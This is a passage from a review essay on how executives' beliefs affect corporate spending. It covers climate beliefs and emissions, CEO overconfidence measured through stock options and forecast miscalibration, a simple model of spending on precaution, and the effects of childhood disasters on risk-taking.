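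These figures are rough because the finance chiefs chose from categories such as "large positive impact", which Srivastava and colleagues converted into a 20 percent increase in spending. Still, the survey gives some idea of how far planned spending exceeds actual spending. In 2021, companies expected climate-related investment of 3.4 percent over the next three years. In 2023, they reported 2.5 percent for the previous three. The two periods overlap by only two years, and companies may have scheduled their largest projects for late in the forecast period, so we would not attribute the whole difference to companies investing less than they planned.

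In the same survey, finance chiefs who regarded climate change as a more important source of uncertainty for their business also expected to invest more because of it. This comes close to linking executives' own views to investment, but the same person supplied both answers, and the survey recorded expected rather than actual investment. The company's circumstances could also explain the link, since a company that uses a lot of energy has good reason to worry about climate policy and to invest in efficiency, whoever runs its finances.

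### Beliefs about regulation and actual emissions

*Climate Regulation and Emissions Abatement* (Ramadorai and Zeni, 2023) uses data on both companies' stated beliefs and their later emissions, taken from questionnaires that listed North American companies returned to CDP between 2011 and 2017. The companies reported when and how strongly they expected climate regulation to affect them, what emissions cuts they planned, and how much they were emitting.

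Companies' beliefs and emissions both shifted around the Paris climate agreement of December 2015. In 2015, companies with published plans to cut emissions raised their expectations of regulation, while companies without plans lowered theirs, perhaps because oil prices had fallen, and raised them in 2016. Both groups cut emissions sharply between 2016 and 2017, but the companies with plans cut much more, even though they had changed their beliefs less.

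To explain this, Ramadorai and Zeni built a model of a company that expects a carbon tax of uncertain size. Cutting emissions early reduces the future tax but also reduces output, and changing quickly costs more than changing slowly. The model fitted best with an expected tax of about $80 per tonne, but it predicted much smoother changes than occurred. The fit improved when they added a second company and assumed that polluting becomes less profitable when a rival cuts its emissions, because the polluter looks worse by comparison. They estimated this concern for reputation at about 15 percent of the expected cost of the tax.

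The researchers then tested the model on data it had not been fitted to. After President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris agreement, companies expected weaker regulation. With these new beliefs and its settings unchanged, the model correctly predicted the pattern of emissions. This is better evidence than a good fit to past data. The result also suggests that imitation can amplify the effect of beliefs, whereas the institutional theorists expected imitation to leave executives little influence.

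However, Ramadorai and Zeni measured what a company reported, which may differ from what its CEO believed. They also measured beliefs about regulation, not about the harm from warming. A CEO who expects a large enough carbon tax will replace the company's boilers even if they think climate change is harmless. Political announcements may also have changed what investors and customers wanted, so companies' changed beliefs may not have caused all of the change in emissions.

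Very few researchers have asked executives what they believe about climate change and then tracked their companies' spending. Most of the evidence lacks a measure of either the executives' own beliefs or the spending.

| What the researchers counted | What stood for belief | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions reporting, appointments, coalitions and pledges | Directors' donations to green candidates | Green directors study |
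| Environmental ratings and rule-breaking | Opinion around headquarters | Afzali and colleagues |
| Environmental performance, including commitments | Words in the CEO's letters | Alshorman and colleagues |
| Emissions | Opinion around facilities and headquarters | Dowell and colleagues |
| Emissions | The company's stated expectations of regulation | Ramadorai and Zeni |
| Expected capital spending | The finance chief's view of climate change as a source of uncertainty | Srivastava and colleagues |

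### Changing beliefs by experiment

An experiment can separate the effect of a belief from the effects of the circumstances that usually come with it. The researcher gives randomly chosen participants information that changes their belief, then checks whether they make different decisions from the other participants.

Ceccarelli and Ramelli (2024), in *Climate Transition Beliefs*, ran an experiment with American retail investors, individuals who invest their own savings. In January 2024 they showed some participants an optimistic 90-second video about how the shift to clean energy had recently accelerated, and others a pessimistic video about the obstacles to it. Both videos were truthful. Afterwards, those who saw the optimistic video expected renewable sources to supply 63.5 percent of American electricity in 2050 on average, compared with 58.3 percent among those who saw the pessimistic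 one. The optimistic group also expected higher returns and lower risk from a low-carbon investment fund.

Participants then chose between the low-carbon fund and a conventional one for a hypothetical $10,000 investment. In the optimistic group, 62.0 percent chose the low-carbon fund, compared with 60.8 percent in the pessimistic group, a difference that could easily be chance. In August 2024, Ceccarelli and Ramelli repeated the experiment with 1,001 new participants, who could divide the money between the funds. The optimistic group put 61 percent into the low-carbon fund and the pessimistic group 56 percent, a statistically significant difference. A modest change in belief seems to have shifted some money between the funds without changing many people's minds about which was better. If executives respond similarly, a change in belief would be more likely to change the size of an efficiency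 budget than a yes-or-no decision on new boilers.

In a separate survey, Ceccarelli and Ramelli also found that optimism about clean energy was more closely linked to green investment among people without strong environmental values. People with such values may choose a green fund whatever return they expect, so their forecasts about clean energy would be a poor predictor of their spending.

These results don't show that a video would change a company's budget, because the participants were spending imaginary money and answered to no board or shareholders. Executives' views may, however, be no firmer than those of private investors. In *Global warming expectations of German firm representatives are overly optimistic*, Schober and Schmiedeberg (2025) ran an information experiment with representatives of German companies and concluded that their expectations were also uncertain and easily influenced.

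Hahn, Pioch and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Carbon-Reducing Investments?*, asked professional managers how much they would invest in cutting emissions at imaginary companies. The researchers varied the financial return, the number of investors who cared about carbon, the disclosure rules, the company's emissions relative to its peers, and whether managers' pay depended on emissions. Managers who cared more about nature or believed strongly in business ethics chose to invest more. But the return, the number of carbon-conscious investors and the disclosure rules mattered most, and managers with different values responded to these factors in much the same way.

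The researchers could vary the imaginary companies' circumstances but not the managers' values, so the study gives stronger causal evidence about circumstances than about values. Imaginary decisions may also exaggerate the role of values, because managers can look generous without giving anything up. This makes the strong influence of financial return more notable.

Researchers have begun to run similar tests with companies. In *When Do Firms Invest Green?*, Dolls, Link and colleagues had 830 German manufacturers each evaluate five hypothetical green projects to find out how the level and uncertainty of future carbon prices affect investment. Like Ramadorai and Zeni, they tested beliefs about the cost of polluting, not beliefs about the harm it does.

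Another German experiment, *Firms' Climate Expectations and Adaptation Plans*, is designed to test how companies respond to information about physical climate risk. Under the plan in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics trials, half of the companies receive projections of extreme rainfall in their own district and the other half receive general historical figures for Germany. The researchers then ask about expectations, adaptation and investment plans. An October 2025 update put the planned sample at about 6,000 manufacturers. But a company that learns its own site may flood has a selfish reason to act, so even a large effect would reveal little about spending to protect other people.

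## Option holdings and forecasts: overconfidence and spending on precaution

How much a company spends to prevent a loss depends partly on how likely its executives think the loss is. Overconfident executives may underestimate that likelihood. Researchers use "overconfidence" for two errors. One is overrating one's prospects, as when the head of a chemical company assumes that its pressure vessels will outlast everyone else's because its plants are better run. The other is being surer of one's estimates than their accuracy justifies. For example, a CEO may be right that the vessels will last another fifteen years on average, but wrong to rule out a rupture in the next five.

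Executives are unlikely to admit to either error in a questionnaire, so researchers have looked at what CEOs do with their own money and compared finance chiefs' forecasts with what happened.

### CEOs who keep their options

A stock option gives a CEO the right to buy a share in the company at a fixed price, usually for ten years. Suppose the fixed price is $50 and the share now trades at $100. The option is 100 percent "in the money", and the CEO can make $50 a share by exercising it and selling. Waiting will pay more if the price keeps rising. But the CEO's pay, reputation and shares already depend on the company, and the CEO cannot sell the option, so a cautious person would take the profit and invest it elsewhere.

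Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, reasoned that a CEO who keeps such an option year after year must expect the company to do better than investors expect. They studied the CEOs of 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994, using three measures of overconfidence.

| Measure | Who counts as overconfident | Number of CEOs |
|---|---|---|
| Holder 67 | CEOs who at least twice kept an option that was more than 67 percent in the money in its fifth year | 58 of 113 |
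| Longholder | CEOs who ever kept an option until the last year of its life | 85 of 661 |
| Net Buyer | CEOs who, over their first five years in the data, were net buyers of company shares in more years than they were net sellers | 97 of 158 |

The 67 percent threshold comes from a model of a fairly cautious CEO with about two-thirds of their wealth in the company. The Longholder measure depends less on such assumptions, because the typical option that a CEO kept into its last year was 253 percent in the money, and hardly any plausible degree of caution would justify keeping it.

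Inside information probably doesn't explain why CEOs kept options past the threshold. They would have done about as well by cashing in and buying the S&P 500 stock index, which they beat only 46 percent of the time. Many also exercised late repeatedly, and the same person is unlikely to have good private news about a company that regularly. Among CEOs with a suitable option, 32 percent of those who had never exercised late before did so, compared with 64 percent of those who had done it once and 94 percent of those who had done it three times.

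The three measures are only weakly correlated. The correlation between Holder 67 and Longholder was 0.25, and Net Buyer was almost unrelated to either. Its correlation with Longholder was 0.01, which is no evidence that the two capture the same thing, although Malmendier and Tate took the positive correlations as a sign that all three measures do.

### Investment that follows the cash

Malmendier and Tate expected overconfidence to affect investment in two opposing ways. An overconfident CEO overrates the company's projects and wants to invest too much. In their model, a realistic CEO stops investing when the last dollar is expected to return one dollar, while a CEO who overestimates returns by 25 percent continues until it is really expected to return only 80 cents. But an overconfident CEO also thinks the company's shares are worth more than their price, and so is reluctant to fund projects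 by selling new ones. They therefore predicted that such a CEO would overinvest when the company has plenty of cash and hold back when it does not.

The data fitted this prediction. For each extra dollar of cash flow, companies whose CEOs met the Holder 67 test invested about 23 cents more than other companies did. The link was just as strong among CEOs who had lost money by holding an option too long, which counts against inside information as the explanation. With the Longholder measure, the link was significant only in the fifth of companies most dependent on selling shares to raise money. A companion article, *Does Overconfidence Affect Corporate Investment?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2005), reported similar results using press portrayals of CEOs to measure overconfidence.

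The effect is much smaller in newer data. An appendix to Malmendier and Tate's *Behavioral CEOs* repeats the test on 2,341 companies between 1997 and 2012, using a slightly stricter version of Longholder. Longholder CEOs invested an extra 1 to 2 cents per dollar of cash flow, compared with 13 to 24 cents in the original study. The effect was 2 to 5 cents at companies without high credit ratings. There was no effect at companies with high ratings, as one would expect if these companies can borrow easily and do not need to sell shares.

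Selection is also a problem. Malmendier and Tate compared CEOs of the same company by allowing each company in the original sample its own normal response to cash flow. The Longholder estimate then fell to the bottom of its range and did not pass every statistical test. Few companies had both an overconfident CEO and one who was not overconfident during the period, so this comparison is weak evidence either way.

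These results are about total capital spending, which includes both new production lines and replacement pressure vessels. They suggest that an overconfident CEO's budget will rise and fall more with the company's cash, but they don't show how the CEO will divide it. Malmendier and Tate did not test this, but a CEO who overrates the production line's returns would presumably favour it over the vessels, especially when the company has cash for only one.

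### What assessors saw in these CEOs

Longholder became probably the most widely used measure of CEO overconfidence, although it is only a proxy. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) compared it with personality assessments by ghSMART, a consulting firm that interviews candidates for top jobs. Each interview lasts about four hours and covers the candidate's life from childhood on. The assessor then grades the candidate on 30 characteristics, and the researchers used 28 of them.

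Of more than 2,600 candidates, 67 ran listed companies, and nine of those were Longholders. The nine had significantly lower grades for ten characteristics, including analytical skill, organisation, keeping commitments, listening and openness to criticism. This mostly matches what psychologists have found about overconfident people. However, earlier research suggested that overconfident CEOs would be calm under pressure and quick to act, and the Longholders scored lower on both.

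The grades tend to rise and fall together, so Kaplan and colleagues also combined them into a few broader scores. Longholders scored lower on the score for general ability. The researchers connect this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that less competent people overestimate themselves more because they cannot recognise their own mistakes.

The link with ability suggests another explanation for the earlier results. A less able CEO might keep an option too long through poor judgement. Kaplan and colleagues note in a 2021 revision of their study that such a CEO might also treat this year's cash flow as a budget limit, so investment would follow cash flow even without overconfidence. They did find that investment followed cash flow more closely under less able CEOs. But Longholder still predicted this pattern after they controlled for ability, so it seems to capture something besides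 ability.

The study included only nine Longholders, so two or three unusual people could change the results. The assessors also never graded overconfidence itself. The study is reasonable evidence that Longholders as a group are overconfident, but an unexercised option is weak evidence that a particular CEO is.

### Finance chiefs' forecasts

Option holdings are a sign of optimism about the company, but they are weak evidence of whether executives are too sure of their estimates, which may matter more for rare accidents. Researchers at Duke University have measured this directly by asking American finance chiefs every quarter what the S&P 500 will return over the next year. The finance chiefs give a best guess, a low figure they think the return has a one in ten chance of falling below, and a high figure they think it has a one in ten chance of exceeding. If they judge their uncertainty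 correctly, the return should fall between the low and high figures 80 percent of the time.

In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey analysed more than 13,300 of these forecasts from 2001 to 2011. The return fell within the range only 36 percent of the time, and only 59 percent of the time even in the calmest quarters.

All the finance chiefs who answered in the same quarter were forecasting the same return, so the thousands of forecasts cover only 40 outcomes, some of them during the financial crisis. Bad luck could explain part of the result, but not how narrow the ranges were, because anyone could have looked up past returns. The low and high figures were 14.5 percentage points apart on average, while the equivalent range of actual returns was 42.2 points.

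*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the data and found that the ranges had become less reliable. Since 2011, only 24 percent had included the actual return. The finance chiefs' best guesses were right on average, at about 5 percent a year, so they were overconfident in their forecasts but not too optimistic about the market.

This error makes rare losses seem much rarer than they are. Between 1950 and 2018, the S&P 500 lost more than 12.5 percent in about one year in ten. According to Boutros and colleagues, the finance chiefs' ranges imply an average standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. If their best guess is a 5 percent return and returns follow a normal distribution, the chance of such a loss is less than one in a thousand.

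The finance chiefs learned slowly from their mistakes. After a return fell outside their range, they widened their next range by an average of 2 points, when it needed to be almost 30 points wider. They adjusted most after their first miss and not at all by their ninth. Those whose early ranges were the least realistic also adjusted the least. Boutros and colleagues show that a rational learner who started with a very firm belief would behave in roughly this way, because each new surprise would change that belief only slightly. If executives learn about accidents in the same way, those with the least realistic beliefs about the risk will change them least after a near miss.

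Ben-David and colleagues found that finance chiefs who gave narrow ranges for the stock market also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own projects, which suggests that their overconfidence extended to their own business. Their companies tended to invest and borrow more. Investment also rose in the years after such a finance chief joined, although the researchers say they cannot conclude that the hire caused the increase. Usually only 5 to 8 percent of those invited answered the survey, so the respondents may be better or worse calibrated than the typical finance chief.

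### Illustration: from a believed risk to a budget

A simple model shows how much difference such errors could make to spending on precaution. The numbers are invented. Suppose a chemical company's old pressure vessels could rupture next year and cause a loss *L* of $10,000 million. The CEO believes that the chance of this is *p* if the company does nothing, and has to decide how many millions, *s*, to spend on prevention. The company itself would bear a share *φ* (the Greek letter phi) of the loss, and other people would bear the rest. The CEO chooses *s* to make this total as small as possible:

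*s + φLp·exp(−ks)*

The first term is the cost of prevention, and the second is the loss the company can still expect. The factor exp(−ks) is the fraction of the original risk that remains after spending *s*, and *k* measures how well prevention works. With *k* = 0.05, each $1 million removes about 5 percent of the remaining risk, and $14 million halves it.

The CEO should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, which happens when:

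*s = ln(kφLp) / k*

If *kφLp* is below 1, even the first dollar saves less than a dollar in expected losses, so the CEO spends nothing. If the CEO believes the risk is 1 percent and the company bears the whole loss, *kφLp* is 0.05 × 1 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 5. The natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.61, and dividing that by 0.05 gives spending of about $32 million.

| Believed risk (*p*) | Share of the loss the company bears (*φ*) | *kφLp* | Spending (*s*) |
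|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 5 | $32 million |
| 0.3% | 1 | 1.5 | $8 million |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.5 | Nothing |
| 1% | 0.2 | 1 | Nothing |

A CEO who thinks the risk of a rupture is 1 percent spends $32 million on precaution, one who thinks it is 0.3 percent spends $8 million, and one who thinks it is 0.1 percent spends nothing, though all three would say that a rupture is very unlikely. If the true risk is 1 percent, spending $32 million reduces it to 0.2 percent, while spending $8 million reduces it only to about 0.7 percent. The spending plus the remaining expected loss then comes to $52 million for the first CEO, $75 million for the second and $100 million for the third.

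In the last row of the table, the CEO judges the risk correctly, but the company would bear only a fifth of the loss. This could happen because the victims live outside the plant and cannot prove their claims, or because the company is worth only $2,000 million and would go bankrupt before paying more. In the second case, a bigger possible disaster does not lead to more spending on precaution, because the company can lose no more than $2,000 million whether the damage is $10,000 million or $100,000 million.

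It is therefore impossible to tell from a small budget alone whether the company bears little of the loss or its CEO thinks the risk is low. A company that bears 30 percent of the loss and whose CEO puts the risk at 1 percent will spend $8 million, and so will one that bears all of the loss and whose CEO puts the risk at 0.3 percent. An investigator who finds after an accident that a company had cut its maintenance budget faces the same difficulty. The two causes need different remedies. Tougher liability laws raise *φ*, but a CEO who puts the risk at 0.1 percent spends nothing even when *φ* is 1. Malmendier and Tate similarly argue that giving overconfident CEOs more shares will not correct their investment decisions, because they already believe they are acting in the shareholders' interest.

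Values enter the model through *φ* too. A CEO who cares about harm to the neighbours will act as if *φ* were higher than the company's legal share. Overconfidence could also affect *k*. A CEO with too much faith in the company's engineers might think each million dollars spent removes 10 percent of the remaining risk instead of 5, and would then spend $23 million instead of $32 million.

Real precautions are more complicated than this, because a company cannot replace half a pressure vessel and regulators may require a minimum whatever the CEO believes. The exact figures matter less than the pattern, which is that spending falls to zero while the CEO still believes the risk is well above zero.

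### Gold miners who changed their cover

Few studies have compared overconfidence with spending on accident prevention, but several have looked at financial precautions, which are easier to measure. A gold-mining company can hedge, or protect itself, against a fall in the gold price by signing a derivative contract that fixes the price of gold it will deliver later. Managers who cannot predict the gold price have little reason to keep changing how much they hedge.

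Adam, Fernando and Golubeva (2015), in *Managerial overconfidence and corporate risk management*, tested whether success makes managers overconfident about their predictions. A 2012 working paper version by Adam and colleagues describes the data, which cover 92 North American gold miners between 1989 and 1999. The researchers calculated each company's hedge ratio, the share of its expected production that it had covered. They measured speculation by how much this ratio changed over a quarter:

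*speculation = |ln(hedge ratio at the end ÷ hedge ratio at the start)|*

A miner that raises its hedge ratio from 40 to 60 percent of production scores 0.41, and so does one that cuts it from 60 to 40. To test whether the changes made money, the researchers compared the cash from each company's contracts with what it would have received by keeping its hedge ratio constant. The average gain was about zero, so these managers seem to have had no special ability to predict the gold price.

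Managers speculated more after a gain but did not speculate less after a loss. Adam and colleagues explain this by self-attribution, the tendency to credit successes to skill and blame failures on bad luck. Someone who does this will become more confident over time even if their results are no better than chance. Each year without a rupture might similarly strengthen a chemical company CEO's belief that the plants are well run, even if the company has only been lucky.

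The study shows overconfidence only indirectly, because it did not measure any individual manager's beliefs. It also does not show that overconfident managers take fewer precautions, because a mining company that suddenly doubled its hedging would count as a heavy speculator even though it was better protected than before.

### Banks before the 2008 crisis

Bank lending provides clearer evidence on precaution. A bank protects itself by turning down risky borrowers and limiting how much of its business it finances with debt, both of which reduce its profits in good years. *CEO overconfidence and financial crisis* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2016) covers listed American banks over a period that included the Russian crisis of 1998 and the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and uses CEOs' stock options to identify which of them were overconfident.

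*CEO Overconfidence and Financial Crisis* (Lin, 2016), a summary by one of the researchers, reports that in normal years, banks with overconfident CEOs increased their loans by about 15 percent a year, compared with about 10 percent at other banks. Their real estate loans grew by 18 percent, compared with less than 7 percent. Their debt relative to the market value of the bank also grew faster. During the crises, more of their loans went bad.

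| During the crisis years | Banks with overconfident CEOs | Other banks |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced their CEO | 25.9% | 15.8% |
| Failed | 10.4% | 4.2% |

These CEOs' behaviour is easier to explain if they believed that the risk, *p*, was small. They had kept options that would lose most of their value if the bank got into trouble, whereas a CEO who saw a crash coming would have cashed them in. This does not fit very well with another common explanation for reckless lending, that bankers knew the risks but expected others to pay for them (a low *φ* in the illustration).

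Low *φ* may still have made the damage worse. Liu, Le and Thompson (2022), in *CEO overconfidence and bank systemic risk*, found that American banks with overconfident CEOs had higher systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads through the whole financial system. They measured overconfidence partly from the language in annual reports, so their result does not depend on options alone. *Bank systemic risk and CEO overconfidence*, which covers 1995 to 2014, also found that such banks contributed more to systemic risk, particularly during the financial crisis. A bank's shareholders bear only part of that harm, so even a realistic CEO working for them would take too few precautions for society, and an overconfident one would take even fewer.

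This evidence does not show that the CEOs caused the lending. Banks that had an overconfident CEO in 1997 were still likely to have one before the 2007 crisis, despite heavy losses in 1998. Lin concludes that some banks have an aggressive culture and hire CEOs to match. If so, the board might never hire a more cautious CEO, or hiring one might change little. Fast growth could also help get a CEO classified as overconfident, because a rising share price makes the options the CEO holds on to more valuable.

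Outside limits seem to reduce the problem. *Déjà Vu*, a study of mortgage lending after the crisis, found that banks with overconfident CEOs were still more likely to approve risky borrowers, but that tighter regulation and monitoring had weakened the link. The link was stronger where the CEO was powerful and governance was weak, which is consistent with the research on managerial discretion.

### Hubris and social responsibility

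A 2015 study of large American companies by Yi Tang and colleagues found that those whose CEOs had more hubris, or exaggerated confidence in their own judgement, did fewer socially responsible things and more irresponsible ones. The link was weaker at companies that depended more on the support of outsiders such as customers and suppliers.

This result fits the model, since people who can withdraw their support from a careless company make it bear more of the harm it causes. But we would also expect it if CEOs with hubris paid less attention to other people's opinions, whatever they believed about risk. The outcome was again a set of ratings, which are a poor guide to spending on accident prevention.

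### The case for overconfident CEOs

David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh argued in 2012 that a CEO's overconfidence can help a company innovate. Most new products fail, and a CEO whose wealth depends on the company may be more reluctant to try them than shareholders would like, since shareholders can spread their money over many companies. A CEO who overestimates the chance of success will be less reluctant. Hirshleifer and colleagues found that companies with overconfident CEOs invested more in research, obtained more patents and produced more innovation for each dollar of research spending. The benefit appeared only in innovative industries.

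Kaplan and colleagues add that a CEO who visibly bets their own wealth on the company may persuade employees and suppliers to commit themselves too. In their own data, however, the assessors gave Longholders lower grades for creativity. This does not necessarily conflict with the much larger study of patents, since a CEO can fund inventive people without being inventive. Nine Longholders are also too few to outweigh that study.

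The gain from innovation and the loss from neglected precautions may come from the same belief. A CEO who overrates the company's chances will approve a research project that a more realistic person would reject, and may also turn down new pressure vessels. A failed research project usually costs the company no more than it spent, but a ruptured vessel can cost many times the price of replacing it, and other people may bear much of that cost. A board might therefore want an overconfident CEO to choose research projects but someone else to set the safety budget.

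## Early-life experience as a natural experiment in risk-taking

A CEO's option holdings depend partly on how the company's shares have done, so they are an imperfect sign of what the CEO believes. Childhood experiences don't have this problem. If a flood killed people in a future CEO's home county forty years before the appointment, the company's policies cannot have caused it, and the child did not choose to live there. Researchers treat such events as natural experiments, in which chance partly substitutes for random assignment.

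Adult experiences are harder to interpret because adults choose where to work. *Climate Boards* (2025), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a study that linked company directors to disasters causing more than $1 billion of damage in counties where they had worked. People who take a job in a hurricane zone may already differ from those who avoid one.

Selection by boards can still bias studies of childhood experience. If the board of the chemical company with the old pressure vessels has already decided to pay off debt, it may pick a cautious CEO to do so. A deadly childhood flood may have made that CEO cautious, even if the board never heard about it, but the company's debt would have fallen anyway.

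### Deadly disasters and corporate risk

Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (2017), in *What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving*, studied 1,508 American-born CEOs of listed companies between 1992 and 2012. For each CEO, they counted deaths from earthquakes, hurricanes, floods and other natural disasters in the county of birth when the CEO was between 5 and 15, and divided the total by the county's population. The extreme group was the tenth of CEOs whose counties had the highest death rates. The moderate group was everyone else whose county had at least one such death.

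They expected the two groups to differ in opposite directions, because a child who lives through a disaster without seeing its worst effects may become less afraid of danger, while one who sees many deaths may become more afraid. The results fit this idea. The table compares both groups with CEOs whose counties had no deadly disasters in those years.

| Company outcome | Average | Moderate exposure | Extreme exposure |
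|---|---|---|---|
| Debt as a share of assets | 25.4% | 3.3 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Cash as a share of assets | About 11% | 1.2 points lower | 2.2 points higher |
| Chance of announcing an acquisition in a year | 30% | 6.1 points higher | 8.1 points lower |
| Yearly volatility of the share price | 35.1% | 3.7 points higher | 3.6 points lower |

Banks charged companies run by CEOs from the moderate group about 0.2 percentage points more interest than those run by unexposed CEOs, and charged companies run by the extreme group about 0.2 points less. The moderate group's companies were also more likely to go bankrupt.

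These comparisons control for the CEO's birth year and home state, the company, and the home county's death rate from disasters between 1900 and 2010, so the remaining differences in exposure mostly reflect whether a disaster happened to strike during those ten years of the CEO's childhood. Bernile and colleagues also compared CEOs from counties that had a major disaster with CEOs who were children at the time in unaffected counties within 100 miles. Again, the exposed CEOs' companies borrowed less and made fewer acquisitions.

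Bernile and colleagues also gave every CEO a random birth county and repeated the analysis 500 times. About 5 percent of the estimates were statistically significant, as expected by chance. This is reassuring because when Jarosiewicz and Ross scrambled managers' careers, the manager effects stayed about as strong as before. Bernile and colleagues knew where the CEOs were born but not where they grew up. However, the results were stronger among the three-quarters of CEOs who had received their Social Security number, typically in their teens, in the state where they were born.

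We find the result for extreme exposure easier to believe than the one for moderate exposure. About two-thirds of the CEOs had at least one deadly disaster in their county, much like the general population, so the moderate group makes up more than half the sample. In a populous county, a single death in a storm was enough to put a CEO in that group, and a child there might never have heard of the storm. Yet such weak exposure goes with a difference in debt about as large as the one for extreme exposure, which is odd.

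To address selection, Bernile and colleagues studied 85 CEO changes whose timing was unrelated to the company's plans. In 41 of them, the old and new CEOs' childhood exposure implied different attitudes to risk. Debt rose by 2 points more after a switch to a supposedly bolder CEO than after a switch to a supposedly more cautious one, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. They concede that this does not rule out selection, because boards still chose the successors.

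### The Depression, military service and recessions

Malmendier, Tate and Yan (2011), in *Overconfidence and Early-life Experiences*, found that CEOs who grew up during the Great Depression avoided debt and relied heavily on their companies' own earnings. Nearly every American born in the 1920s lived through the Depression, so researchers can compare these CEOs only with people of other ages, who differ in many other ways. Many men of that generation also fought in the Second World War, and Malmendier and colleagues found that CEOs with military experience followed more aggressive policies and borrowed more, the opposite of the Depression finding.

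Benmelech and Frydman (2015), in *Military CEOs*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about military service. They found that CEOs who had served invested less, did better during industry downturns and were less likely to be involved in fraud. Because people who volunteer may differ from those who don't, the study used variation in the likelihood of serving that was outside the future CEOs' control.

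These two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can borrow more while investing less. But a board would get a different answer from each study about whether a former officer would be bold or careful. Military service may also change more than attitudes to risk. Benmelech and Frydman note that armed forces train people to command, so a veteran may run a company differently because of skills rather than beliefs.

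The fraud result is large but based on few cases. Dawn (2015), a Pakistani newspaper, reported that CEOs with military experience were 70 percent less likely than the average CEO to be involved in fraud. According to Fortune China (2014), the researchers had 132 recorded cases from 1994 to 2004. If a fifth of CEOs at the time had served, their companies would have had about 26 of those cases at the average rate and about eight at a rate 70 percent lower. Reclassifying a few cases could therefore change the estimate a good deal.

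People don't choose the state of the economy when they start work. Schoar and Zuo (2011), in *Shaped by Booms and Busts*, found that managers who began their careers in a recession became CEOs sooner, but at smaller companies. As CEOs, they spent less on equipment and research, cut costs more and borrowed less.

The recession itself may not have taught these CEOs to be thrifty. Schoar and Zuo traced most of the effect to the CEOs' first jobs, which tended to be at smaller or private companies. Such employers may teach people to be careful with money, or they may promote a different sort of person. Schoar and Zuo (2016) also report in *Recession CEOs Have an Edge* that share prices rose when companies appointed these CEOs, which they take as a sign that such people are in short supply. If investors can recognise and value this management style, boards probably can too, so some boards that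 already want to cut spending may hire these CEOs for that reason.

### Childhood disasters and harm to others

Borrowing and acquisitions mainly affect a company's investors and lenders. O'Sullivan, Zolotoy and Fan (2021), in *CEO early-life disaster experience and corporate social performance*, studied effects on other people using KLD's social responsibility ratings of 286 large American companies between 1995 and 2010. They counted a CEO as exposed if a disaster had killed at least ten people in the county where the CEO lived between the ages of 5 and 15. The disasters included plane crashes, fires and mine explosions as well as natural disasters. The sample had 453 CEOs, of whom 69 were exposed.

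The researchers expected these CEOs to show post-traumatic growth, the psychologists' term for positive changes after a trauma, such as a greater sense of responsibility towards others. Companies did have better net ratings under exposed CEOs, by about a third of the gap between the companies at the 25th and 75th percentiles. The difference came from fewer recorded concerns, such as fines for breaking environmental rules. Recorded strengths were not significantly higher. Exposed CEOs also used more words related to attachment to others in calls with investors, which is some support for post-traumatic growth as the explanation.

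This is closer to precaution than most findings on social responsibility are, because it concerns avoiding harm rather than doing visible good works. The difference in net ratings was only just significant, but the difference in concerns was much clearer. Both differences come from companies that had an exposed CEO at one time and an unexposed CEO at another, and there cannot have been many such companies.

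The sample may also contain fewer separate disasters than the number of exposed CEOs suggests. About 41 of the 69 had lived through an earthquake or a similar event. Earthquakes that kill ten or more people are rare in the United States, so a handful may account for most of these CEOs. Those CEOs would then share a home region and a generation as well as a disaster. O'Sullivan and colleagues controlled for birth year and home location, but these controls leave even fewer CEOs to compare.

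O'Sullivan and colleagues found no effect when they compared different companies, rather than the same company under different CEOs. They suggest that CEOs who lived through a disaster try to improve their own company rather than outdo others, or that lasting differences between companies hide the effect. Either way, an outsider could not identify the more responsible companies just by knowing which CEOs had lived through a disaster.

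The results also appear to conflict with those of Bernile and colleagues. In a county of a million people, a disaster that killed ten would be enough for O'Sullivan and colleagues to count a CEO as exposed. But that is a death rate of only 0.001 percent, and Bernile and colleagues found that risk-taking peaked at about 0.05 percent. They would probably put the same CEO in the moderate group, whose companies take more risks. Both findings could be true, since a CEO may borrow heavily and still take care not to harm people living nearby. But a board could not tell from them whether this CEO would replace the pressure vessels.

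### Natural hazards and climate policy

If childhood disasters change what CEOs do by changing their beliefs about a particular risk, the type of disaster should matter. Busch, Szymczak and Wagner (2025), in *Climate (In)action?*, tested this with 447 American-born CEOs and their companies' climate policies between 1991 and 2018. Floods and heatwaves, unlike earthquakes, should make climate change seem more real. Companies whose CEOs had experienced natural hazards of any kind had more climate-friendly policies, but the same effect did not appear for climate-related hazards alone.

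*Essays on Sustainable Finance* (Wagner, 2024) includes an earlier version of the study with detailed figures. One of its measures was a rating agency's 0-to-100 score for how companies handled emissions. Adjusted for the score before the CEO arrived, scores were 16 points higher at companies whose CEO's birth county had any deadly natural hazard during the CEO's childhood. For climate-related hazards, the difference was 2 points and not statistically significant. In high-emission industries, companies whose CEOs had experienced climate-related hazards scored about 5 points lower than those whose CEOs had not.

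That version suggests that people who have seen such disasters may feel overwhelmed and avoid the subject, and that cutting emissions may threaten a polluting company's whole business. A simpler possibility is that the effect has little to do with climate beliefs. An earthquake could make someone feel more responsible for other people, as O'Sullivan and colleagues argue, without changing that person's views on carbon dioxide.

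We would not put much weight on the 16-point difference. In Heubeck and Ahrens' data, the most liberal and most conservative CEOs differed by only 3.4 points on a broader ESG score, and it would be surprising if a childhood storm mattered almost five times as much as politics. The emissions scores covered only 180 CEOs, followed over several years for a total of 1,029 observations. Because each CEO's childhood is the same every year, the extra years add less information than they seem to. Wagner also reports that, in a second set of ratings, exposed CEOs tended to join companies whose climate policies were already better, which suggests selection.

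The general finding has some further support from *CEO's Early-life Experience of Disasters and Corporate Environmental Performance* (2025), which also links childhood disasters to better environmental performance.

### Many experiences to choose from

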